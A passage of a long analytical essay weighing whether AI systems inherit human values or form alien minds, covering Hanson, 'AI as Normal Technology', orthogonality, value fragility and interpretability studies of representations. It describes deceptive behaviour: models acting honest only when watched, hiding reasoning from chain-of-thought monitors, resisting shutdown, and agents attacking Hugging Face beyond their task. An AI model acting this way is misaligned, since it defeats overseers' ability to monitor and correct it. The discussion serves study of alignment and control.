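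Hanson also compares the spread of AIs through the space of possible minds to people leaving Earth. Someone might want to forbid people to leave because those living elsewhere would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. Hanson thinks this would be a mistake, because before anyone has left there are not yet two sides, only different kinds of future descendants.

He allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. For AI, that exception covers nearly everyone. Although anyone's grandchildren might go to space, no one's biological descendants can become AIs unless uploading becomes possible.

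### How strong are the steps?

The claim that selection can act on things other than DNA is the safest step in the argument. AI would still be an unusual case, because designers choose many of the features that pass from one version to the next. Minsky called this "unnatural selection" and pointed out that it can follow explicit plans. Moravec went further and expected culture to break free of its Darwinian roots altogether. If they are right, habits common among evolved creatures are only a rough guide to what designed ones will do.

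Hanson says in the Quillette essay that culture overtook DNA at least ten thousand years ago, but in the post on descendants he says it was many hundreds of thousands. Others accept the broad idea, including people who reject his conclusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, observe that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors and owe their greater power to knowledge and tools. Farrell and colleagues say that the ability to learn from other people is arguably the secret of our evolutionary success, but they add that culture works only because individuals can perceive the world, test their beliefs against it and invent new goals. Even if culture explains most of how human life has changed, a machine could inherit our culture without the abilities that make it useful to us.

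The weakest step is the claim that AIs inherit human culture, because "inherit" can mean either learning about a value or coming to hold it. Hanson says that people are endowing AIs with tendencies to express and value love, laughter, law, democracy and liberty. But an AI can know about these values without holding them, and only its behaviour can show whether it holds them. Inheritance is also uneven. Farrell and colleagues point out that large models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, so AIs are more likely to inherit a widespread custom than a local one.

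Hanson's reason for expecting AIs to pass this culture on is even weaker. He says people give AIs human tendencies because they want AIs to interact with them and share their world. An AI that designs its successor may not have that motive, and Hanson says only that it will tend to pass on the same features.

### Four objections

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), by a blogger who studies memes, argues that Hanson mixes up different lines of descent. A person carries genes, gut bacteria and memes, which are ideas and habits that people copy from one another. Each has its own line of inheritance and its own generations. Machines will probably inherit our memes but not our genes, unless somebody goes to considerable trouble to preserve the genetic information. The blogger sees people's objection to being replaced as competition between lineages rather than an evolutionary mistake.

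The same blogger argues that birth rates are falling because learning and spreading ideas takes time and money that people could otherwise spend on raising children. People in small groups once got many of their ideas from relatives, so an idea that left its holders childless tended to die out with them. Today people get most of their ideas from outside the family, so an idea can spread even if the people who hold it have few children. This is only one theory of the decline, but it shows how a culture could thrive while the population carrying it shrinks. Advanced AI could be an extreme example, since it might not need people at all.

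When people object that AIs have no DNA, Hanson replies that evolution through DNA is a special case of a more general process. That is a good answer to anyone who denies that culture is a form of inheritance. The blogger does not deny this, but asks whether genetic or cultural inheritance should take priority when they conflict.

Other critics say the definition is too broad to prove anything. A reader of Hanson's post doubted that many evolutionary biologists would use the word "descendant" as he does, and the blogger points out that the gut bacteria a person excretes would qualify. Hanson answers that he is using a technical term from the general theory of selection, and that his ranking addresses the objection about pebbles. The ranking does make the definition workable, but the case for AI then depends on the criteria for indulgence rather than on the word "descendant".

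Another reader complained about the jump from what selection favours to what people should want. Hanson doesn't argue in either piece that people should want whatever selection favours, and that would be hard to defend. A couple who use contraception are working against selection, and few people would say they had made a mistake.

His actual argument is narrower. He repeats the charge of "othering" and adds that people are wrongly directing an old fear of strange and powerful outsiders at their own descendants. This could persuade someone whose worry is just a gut feeling, but not someone whose worry is based on how AI systems behave in tests.

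The strongest objection is that AIs will live alongside us. Hanson calls future AIs descendants and not rivals, but he limits this claim to the present. If they arrive within a few decades, most people now alive will meet them. He concedes in his analogy that once people live both on Earth and in space, it may make sense to support one's own side. If so, it also makes sense to prepare beforehand.

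Human generations avoid much of this conflict because the old gradually die. Minsky, writing about why animals age, suggested that evolution may favour offspring who don't have to compete with living parents, and gave the example of an octopus that stops eating after it spawns, and starves. Human parents decline more slowly, over decades. But AIs could reach full strength while humans of every generation were still alive.

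Another gap is that Hanson's rule describes how creatures treat their descendants, while the fear about AI concerns how descendants will treat their ancestors. To an AI, humans would be a powerful contemporary group rather than descendants, and Hanson says evolved things are wary of such groups. If his rule also applied to AIs, it would give us reason to worry.

His answer does not depend on ancestry. He argued in 2023 that to kill everyone, an AI would have to overwhelm all of humanity and every other AI at once. He thought a sudden murderous turn would be very surprising, because automation has improved in small steps for centuries and developers watch and test their systems closely. This forecast, if right, would be just as reassuring about machines that had learned nothing from humans, and descent from human culture would not by itself protect us if the forecast were wrong.

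### AI as a cultural technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans agree with Hanson that large models are full of human culture, but they do not think the models are humanity's descendants. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi (2025) explains in a blog post that culture can pass from one mind to another only through something outside them, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A cultural technology changes how culture is passed on, as printing did, and Shalizi thinks language models do the same.

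Farrell and colleagues also liken large models to market prices. A price condenses many facts about who wants a thing and how hard it is to make, and a buyer can use it without knowing any of them. But it also leaves out a lot, which may include the damage done by pollution. A large model condenses a huge body of text in a similarly useful and incomplete way. When someone asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter, they are dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot's personality is a storytelling device, which Farrell and colleagues place in a line of invented characters that includes Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

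This position is closer to Hanson's than it looks. By his definition a novel is a descendant of its author, so a cultural technology would be a descendant too. He ranks novels low because they depend on humans for their reproduction far more than humans depend on novels. Moravec likewise thought that culture would become independent only when machines could maintain and reproduce themselves. So the disagreement is mainly about whether AI will always need people to copy and use it, as novels do, or become able to continue by itself.

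Farrell and Shalizi restated their view in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but conceded that some of the internal simplifications a language model uses may not match any human concept. A model could therefore be built out of human culture, have no aims, and still work in ways that nobody understands.

Farrell and Shalizi also give a reason to be wary of systems without intentions. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. In their view, the bureaucracy that passed on the figures was not an agent of any kind. If AI is the same sort of technology, the danger would lie in what it leaves out and in who relies on it.

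### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A "normal" technology can still be important, and they expect AI to change the economy profoundly. They think this will take decades, because new methods have to be turned into products and people then have to reorganise their work around them. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

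Narayanan and Kapoor base their case about control on the difference between an AI's capability and its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They argue that an AI could take over only if its growing capability brought it growing power. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent this, so they try to make sure that powerful AIs have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AIs from accumulating power by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. On this approach, it matters little whether AI has inherited our values.

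They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They say that getting someone to give a small bonus to charity proves little about this kind of persuasion, because people often give to charity anyway. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because an AI that could talk its supervisors into harming themselves could probably also talk them into switching off the monitoring.

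Critics have objected to the word "normal". *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That seems right, because a slow arrival gives people time to adapt without limiting what they will have to adapt to. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan's comments as predicting a gradual path, over a few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. If that reading is correct, "normal" is a strange word for what he predicts.

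### What more independent agents would change

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had acknowledged a good deal of progress in AI agents' ability to work independently. Google had announced that a team of agents built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, the two computer scientists and their co-authors wrote that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They also complained that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted the project as part of mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help and without getting stuck.

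They can accept this and keep most of their position. An agent can work alone for a long time without holding power, and it may be capable without being dependable. A paper they co-wrote, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Few companies would leave an agent unsupervised if it usually booked the right flight but occasionally emptied the account.

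Kapoor and Narayanan make another, more important concession in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They explain that their argument about jobs rests on slow adoption, but that their argument about misuse cannot, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. An agent that ignored its instructions wouldn't have to wait either, so slow adoption would offer little protection and safety would depend almost entirely on the controls. Kapoor and Narayanan would have to give up their central claim if agents began to acquire money, computing power or access that nobody had granted them. They would also have to give it up if companies that controlled their agents badly kept prospering, because they predict in their essay that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business.

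Farrell and colleagues have less room to adjust their view, because they define an agent as something that perceives and acts on a changing world, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and devises new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do all this, but wrote in 2025 that every existing system was very far from it. An AI that runs a program it wrote, detects that it failed and changes its plan is already doing some of these things in a limited setting. They could reply that a person still set the goal, and that bureaucracies also adjust their plans without having minds. That reply would fail if a system regularly adopted lasting goals that nobody had given it. They would then have to say that the system was no longer just a cultural technology, even if everything it knew came from human writing.

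Greater independence would strengthen Hanson's case in one way, because an AI that could maintain and copy itself would be much less like a novel and much more like a lineage that can last. But it would also no longer need our support, and it would live beside us as a possible rival. Hanson offered reassurance in 2023 partly because most AIs were just tools and people closely watched the few with anything like desires. That reasoning applies less to an AI the more closely it fits his description of a worthy descendant.

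## Why would a mind made by training be alien?

Hanson's case depends on AIs taking on human values along with the rest of human culture. People who hold the alien-agent view see no reason to expect this by default, and they developed most of their argument before language models existed. They argue that minds can take an enormous range of forms and that a mind's intelligence does not determine what it wants. They also argue that human values are so complicated that values only slightly different from ours could be worthless, and that training tests how a system behaves but not why.

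### From possible minds to alien values

Suppose a mind can be written as a computer program of *n* bits. There are 2ⁿ programs of that length. For a million bits, about the size of a small photograph file, that number has about 300,000 digits. Nearly all of these programs would do nothing useful, but if even a tiny fraction were minds, there would be far more possible minds than people who have ever lived. Humans occupy a small part of this range because they share a brain plan, a set of hormones and a long line of ancestors. People can easily underestimate the range because almost every mind they have talked to was human.

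Most possible minds would be alien, but that tells us little about AI unless developers pick minds at random. Nearly every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet most books in a library make sense because their authors didn't pick letters at random. Training on human text isn't random selection either. Defenders of the continuation view add that a network trained on another network's output tends to approximate the original, and that language models learn from the output of human brains.

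Learning from the same data does not guarantee the same inner workings. A predictor with unlimited computing power could forecast human writing by simulating the physical world with the writers in it, which is not how people understand each other. Real networks have far less computing power, which may push them towards some of the shortcuts that brains use. Researchers would have to examine the networks' inner workings to find out whether it does. The argument from possible minds shows that a human-like AI would need some explanation, but human training data could be that explanation.

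Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A simple model of choice shows why. An agent picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over every possible outcome *o*, where P is the probability of the outcome given the action and U is how much the agent wants the outcome. Intelligence improves the estimates of P and the search for good actions, but it doesn't change U. Two machines could agree on every fact about the world and still fight over computers because one wants to cure malaria and the other wants to count the grains of sand on a beach.

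*arguing orthogonality published form*, a paper posted on LessWrong, compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. It notes that Bostrom's version is narrower, because he uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at achieving goals. Bostrom allowed for some caveats, and exceptions are easy to find. A very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent machine whose main goal was to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence.

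The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A language model learns facts and values from the same sentences and doesn't store them in separate parts, so what it knows and what it wants may be connected in practice. The thesis does rule out the comforting idea that any machine clever enough would work out what is right and then automatically want it. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. An AI with bizarre aims might therefore compete with people for ordinary resources.

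If good aims do not come automatically, developers have to supply them. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that this would take a lot of information. He imagines an AI that cannot learn more from people after its developers finish it, and says it would not behave acceptably if they described its aims in a few lines. For example, a machine told only to keep people safe might lock them all indoors.

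Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, adds that leaving out a single value could ruin everything else. For example, a mind that had nearly every human value but never got bored might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. He concludes that the future will be almost worthless without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals, so this inheritance would still let today's opinions change. An imaginary critic in the essay accuses him of bigotry towards a galaxy full of strange beings, much as Hanson later accused people of "othering" AI. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome such a galaxy, but thinks we will get something dull and pointless instead if the inheritance fails. He and Hanson both see inheritance as essential, but they disagree about how much of it comes without effort.

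How fragile value is depends on how far a system pushes its aims. A city planner who cares only about journey times and has a small budget will fix a few junctions without harming people who like parks. With unlimited power, the same planner would pave over the parks. The argument may also prove too much, because people's values differ too. If every small difference were fatal under extreme optimisation, giving unlimited power to a stranger would be nearly as dangerous as giving it to a machine. Some people who take fragility seriously accept that conclusion. Language models make one version of the worry less pressing, which is that a programmer listing human values might forget one, such as boredom. Boredom comes up often in the human writing that models learn from.

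Even a complete set of training examples would not determine what a system aims at. A training algorithm scores outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score regardless of what happens inside them. Suppose raters reward a model for admitting its mistakes. It might come to care about the truth, learn to say whatever raters like, or learn to play a character who is honest when others are watching. These would look the same in training and differ only when a lie would please the rater or when nobody was going to check.

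Evolution is the usual precedent. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving offspring, but few people try to maximise their number of descendants, and most like sugar and praise. A taste for sugar was useful when ripe fruit was the sweetest food around, but now it contributes to tooth decay. An AI could likewise end up pursuing things that merely happened to accompany high scores in training, and people might not notice until its circumstances changed.

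Upbringing is a more hopeful precedent. Parents also reward behaviour, and many children who are praised for sharing grow up to care about other people. What a learner takes from its rewards depends on its inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Developers can't count on a network having human-like biases, as parents can with a child, although training on human text may give it some.

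### How training differs from evolution and upbringing

Training has something in common with both evolution and upbringing. A model starts from random numbers, so training has to build abilities that evolution gives a child at birth, but the model also learns from examples, as a child does.

| | Evolution | Upbringing | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Surviving offspring | No single one; the child's own drives and other people's approval | Accurate prediction of text, then high scores from graders and tests |
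| Data | Whatever killed or spared our ancestors | Sights, touch, other people and perhaps 100 million words | Trillions of words |
| Body | Always | Hunger, pain, growth and eventually death | Usually none |
| Social dependence | Strong among our ancestors | Years of complete dependence, then mutual need | Dependence on developers, but no need for companions |
| Copying | Half of each parent's genes | Teaching, which copies imperfectly | Exact copies, quickly made |

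The objective matters because it determines which aims training rewards. A child is born with affection and fear, and parents work with them. A network starts with no such drives, so any concern for others has to come from the text or the scores. Rewarding a model for finishing a task, however it does so, doesn't encourage that concern. Developers have one advantage over evolution, which could shape values only indirectly because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify what a person should think in every situation. Developers can adjust every number in a network in response to one bad answer, so the human sweet tooth may be too pessimistic a precedent for AI training.

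A child learns words from the consequences of what she does. She learns "hot" by touching a stove and "sorry" by making her sister cry. A model learns the same words without those experiences. It may have a larger moral vocabulary than most philosophers and still lack the experiences that make people care about what the words describe. But its training data also includes arguments for and against many creeds, which might make it less parochial than someone who grew up in one village.

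Many human values concern things that happen to bodies, such as pain, illness and death. A system that can't be hurt might understand cruelty only as something people write about. But much human cruelty comes from appetite and fear, and a machine without a body may lack those too. It could still resist being switched off, if only because that would stop it from finishing its work.

Guilt, gratitude and a sense of fairness plausibly arose because our ancestors could not survive alone, and a group could punish or abandon anyone who cheated. A model in training depends on its graders, but it could learn to please them without caring what happens to them afterwards, as a waiter can with customers. Even a dictator needs cooks and soldiers, but an AI that became able to manage without people would no longer need even to please them.

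Copying a model copies its flaws. Other people can resist one cruel person, but ten thousand copies of a model with the same flaw may all act on it in the same week. Copying also complicates moral ideas that assume each agent has a single life. If a model makes a promise and its developer then makes a thousand copies, it's unclear which of them has to keep it. But exact copying also helps with safety, because developers can test one copy and learn about all the others.

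### "Grown more than designed"

Pachocki reaches a similar conclusion from building these systems. He traces his concern to a night in mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results. He became convinced that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He and a colleague spent the night at the office trying to absorb that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

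He describes AI as "grown more than designed", because a simple training step, repeated on a huge scale, produces a system that works with abstract concepts and can simulate parts of human behaviour. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists do in brains, but they can't describe the whole in terms they fully understand. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He concludes that nobody can assume AI follows human principles by default or extends them to new cases as a person would.

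Extending what was learned to new cases is called generalization, and Pachocki considers it the fundamental challenge of alignment. Someone who learned as a child not to steal bicycles also knows not to steal scooters. As AIs become more capable, they work with more abstract ideas and in settings less like their training, including ones full of other AIs. Goal alignment can come largely from practice at following instructions. Value alignment, as he defines it, requires an AI to act with honesty, integrity and love for humanity even when its instructions conflict, someone is trying to trick it, or it believes nobody is supervising.

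Developers have two main ways to work towards this, and he sees a weakness in each. One is to reward good conduct while training a model on tasks, usually by having another AI judge its actions against a written set of principles. This can work very well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covers. His example is the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things outside their task and against the spirit of their training. They had apparently learned one prohibition but not the reason behind it.

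Developers can also build on what a model absorbed in pretraining, either by adding texts that encourage good behaviour or by bringing out a well-behaved character, as in the persona selection model. Pachocki worries that if developers later train a model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its generally aligned thoughts to suit the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

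He says that being able to check a model's alignment is arguably even more important than the methods for producing it, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization. To do this, OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up.

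He reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining also lets them work out much more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by combining it with monitors that read a network's internal activity.

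His essay gives no figures for this decline, or for his claim that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model did have alien aims, the decline would make developers less likely to find out in time. But it is not evidence that models have such aims, since people's private thoughts are hidden too.

Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece against slowing AI down, objects to the word "grown" as a way of shifting responsibility. It argues that people choose the data and the scoring rule, and can stop the training whenever they like. It also argues that a system can be hard to interpret without being uncontrollable, and that Pachocki turns a temporary gap in knowledge into a claim that AI is unknowable in principle.

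The point about responsibility is fair, and Pachocki could accept it. A farmer chooses the seed and the field and is responsible for the crop, but he doesn't design the plant. Pachocki says that a theory of generalization is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI, so the charge about unknowability misreads him.

Huxiu also traces the fear of AI to Western stories about creations that turn on their makers. It contrasts these with a Chinese tale about the craftsman Yan Shi, whose lifelike puppet offended a king. Yan Shi took the puppet apart and showed him that it was only leather and wood. But the king calmed down because Yan Shi knew what every piece did, and nobody can yet explain a large neural network that way.

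### Hinton's "alien beings"

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, uses stronger language than Pachocki. In a Guardian interview published on 13 October 2026, he said, "Now we're creating alien beings," and warned that people had only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He had been using the phrase for some time. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises a public conversation from July 2025 in which he compared current AI to a cute tiger cub. He used the phrase again on Channel 4 News in November 2026 (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

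In the October interview, reported in Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), he compared AI to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, which also showed humans that they were less central than they had believed. He warned that people do not have as long to come to terms with AI as the Catholic Church took to apologise to Galileo, which was almost 360 years. He puts human interests ahead of those of the new systems, but wants developers to design AIs that can live in balance with people.

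Hinton also said that models trained on everything available on the internet pick up bad tendencies, and that when developers teach them to suppress these tendencies, this is not the same as building a good character. This is his most useful remark about values, but it does not support the word "alien" very well, because the bad tendencies come from us. The correction method he criticizes can leave those tendencies in place even when the model behaves well, and parents who rely on punishment alone have much the same problem.

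Constantin reports that Hinton puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called that estimate unscientific and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. If the estimate is anywhere near right, it is a good reason for caution. But Hinton didn't derive it from how alien the machines are, so it isn't evidence that they are alien.

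### Would visitors from space be stranger?

By some measures, AI is much less strange than actual aliens would be. A language model can explain weddings in fifty languages and write a best man's speech. Visitors from another planet would have learned no human language and read no human books, so they wouldn't know what a wedding was.

A fairer comparison would give the aliens the same education as the AI, for example by bringing alien infants to Earth and raising them in an orphanage on television, video games and the internet. People who think that culture makes the mind will expect the infants to grow up as more or less ordinary earthlings in unusual bodies, while those who think that drives come first will expect them to remain strange even when they speak fluent English. The second group will expect the same of a language model. The two groups would probably disagree about AI even if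 they had the same facts about its training data.

The orphans might also have an advantage over the model. A species that builds spacecraft has almost certainly had to cooperate across generations. Its members probably have young to protect and deaths to fear, and they would know what it is to depend on a neighbour. People would therefore have something to offer them and some idea of how they might respond. A language model can write convincingly about these needs without having any of them. Although its reading makes it closer to us than the orphans are, its needs may be less like ours than theirs.

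Shared needs can also lead to conflict. Bears need food as much as we do, and chimpanzees, which are social and closely related to us, sometimes kill their neighbours over territory. An AI that needs neither food nor land has less reason to fight us for them, unless they would help it achieve its goals. People can often live near bears because they know what bears want, and knowing what an AI wants would help at least as much.

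### How far hard tasks pull a model from its source

Human examples are usually only the start of a model's training, and systems differ in how much they learn from them. At one extreme, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. It knew the rules but had never seen a human game, and professionals found some of its moves strange. A network that has only learned to predict human text is near the other extreme. Reasoning models fall in between because they learn from human text and then from solving problems.

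Pachocki says that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, but it has no comparable way to check whether an adviser was kind. As developers train models on more of these checkable tasks, more of a model's habits will come from what scored well and fewer from what people do.

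This doesn't necessarily erase what the model learned from people. Later training is usually much shorter than pretraining, and it may mostly make existing abilities easier or harder to bring out. The model could keep all its human concepts but use them differently. People also engage in the kind of motivated reasoning Pachocki describes. A model that had learned it might write a thoughtful paragraph about respecting other people's property, then decide that this case was an exception and break in.

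## How much does the thinking inside language models resemble human thinking?

A model could share human concepts without reasoning as humans do, or the reverse, so the two kinds of resemblance need separate evidence. Researchers can look for both because they can read and alter every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a living brain. So far, researchers have found more resemblance in how models categorize things than in how models get from a question to an answer.

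### Comparing which things count as similar

When a network processes a word or a picture, it turns it into a long list of numbers called a representation. There is no point in comparing these lists number by number across two networks, since the 500th number in one has nothing to do with the 500th in the other. Researchers instead ask whether both networks treat the same things as similar. They give each network the same *n* items, find the *k* items closest to each one, and count how many of these neighbours the networks share:

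score = (shared neighbours, added up over all items) ÷ (*n* × *k*)

Suppose one system has learned from text and another from photographs, and we look at the two nearest neighbours of six things.

| Item | Nearest in the text system | Nearest in the photo system | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, horse | wolf, horse | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| Horse | cart, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
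| Cart | car, horse | car, bus | 1 |
| Car | bus, cart | bus, cart | 2 |
| Bus | car, cart | car, cart | 2 |

The systems share 10 neighbours out of 12, which gives a score of 0.83. The systems differ because horses and carts turn up in the same sentences but look nothing alike. Two unrelated systems would share some neighbours by chance, with an expected score of *k*/(*n* − 1). Here that is 2/5, or 0.40, so 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. With ten neighbours among a thousand items, the expected score would be only about 0.01.

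The score ignores distances. If the photo system moved all its animals ten times farther from its vehicles, the table would stay the same.

### Do networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of score to compare 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. The paper then compared language models given captions from Wikipedia with vision models given the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the best of these scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, which is far above chance but far from a complete match.

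Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who compared people to prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. One reason they give is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so networks that learn to do more have fewer ways to differ.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes some of the apparent convergence to the way researchers measured it. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers in their representations, and on measures of a representation's overall shape, longer lists look more alike by chance. They also tend to have more layers, the successive stages through which information passes. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks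 of 40 layers give 1,600 pairs, so the best match can score high by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each picture went with the wrong caption, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted a real score only if it beat nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall shape disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

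*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a reply from September 2026, disputes part of this. It reports that relations between items also agree on the large scale after correction, and that this agreement generally grows with model size, but that the match is much weaker when the measure requires distances to agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. That criticism is fair for the original measures of overall shape, but it applies less to the agreement about neighbours, which remained after the shuffling.

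### Shared world or shared humanity?

Two systems can have the same map and use it differently. A taxi driver and a satnav both represent the same streets as close together, but the driver remembers a route she has taken before, while the satnav compares thousands of possible routes. If two systems represent the same things as close together, that is evidence that their maps are similar, but not evidence of how either system uses its map.

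An AI that had never read a human sentence might still agree with us about which things are alike in many cases. Huh and colleagues attribute the similarity between image and language models to the fact that pictures and captions record the same world. A network that learns either one well will therefore recover some of the same structure. For example, dogs resemble wolves because they share ancestors, and a visitor from another planet could notice the resemblance too.

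Categories that depend on human interests would make a better test of human inheritance. Weeds, for example, have little in common except that gardeners don't want them. A network trained only on plant DNA would have no basis for grouping them, but a language model groups them because people write about them together. The existing comparisons can't fully separate the world's influence from people's, because people also took the photographs and chose what to photograph.

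The same difficulty affects comparisons with brains. In a typical study, people read or listen to a story in a brain scanner. Researchers fit a formula that predicts their brain activity from the numbers inside a language model, then test it on other passages. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews 25 such studies and finds support for the idea that the things that seem to make networks resemble one another, such as size and skill, also make them resemble brains.

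However, with thousands of a model's internal numbers to draw on, such a formula may predict brain activity partly from a passage's topic or the length of its words, even if the model doesn't process language as a brain does. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these fits can produce inflated scores, and that the choice of measure can change which models look most like the brain. A good match also isn't necessarily a sign of human descent. Pierucci and colleagues mention a network whose map of smells predicts neural responses in distantly related animal species, probably because the network and the animals all have to deal with the same chemistry.

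### Predicting what people will choose

Researchers can also test whether a model makes the same choices as a person. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in Nature in 2025) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. Each record described the task in ordinary language, and the model learned to predict what the participant did next. For people whose records were not used in training, it usually predicted choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task.

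Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did, so training on human text was not enough to make the model choose as people do in these experiments. It also had to be trained on millions of examples of the choices themselves.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think. The paper adds that the same method would probably fit any data with enough regularity, including data that had nothing to do with people. Suppose people in a memory test start making mistakes after about seven digits. A model trained on their answers could learn to make mistakes at the same point. It would predict the participants accurately even though it could read all the digits and didn't share their limitation.

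In the terms used for brain models, Centaur simulates people without emulating them, meaning it reproduces their behavior but not the process behind it. A human mistake that it copies may therefore disappear if the model lacks whatever causes that mistake in people. This matters less to a researcher who wants to try out an experiment cheaply before recruiting volunteers.

### Thoughts a model can put into words

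*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of a human-like organisation. Gurnee and colleagues work at the AI company Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They started from global workspace theory, which not all neuroscientists accept. According to the theory, most of the brain's work goes on in specialised systems without our awareness. A few pieces of information enter a shared workspace, where many of those systems can use them and a person can hold them in mind, reason with them and talk about them.

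To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers measured how a small change in each layer's activity affects the chance that the model will produce a given word, immediately or later. Averaging the results over a thousand prompts gave them, for each word, a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce it. They call the set of states that combine a few of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical table that records such effects.

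The researchers then tested whether the model reasons with these patterns. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" without writing the word "spider", but the pattern for "spider" appears in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions that required an unspoken step like this, replacing the pattern for that step changed the answer to match 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

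The J-space makes up only a small part of the model's activity, and Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the rest could influence the model's answers in the same way. They built a fuller representation of each unspoken idea and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers prevented that part from influencing the J-space.

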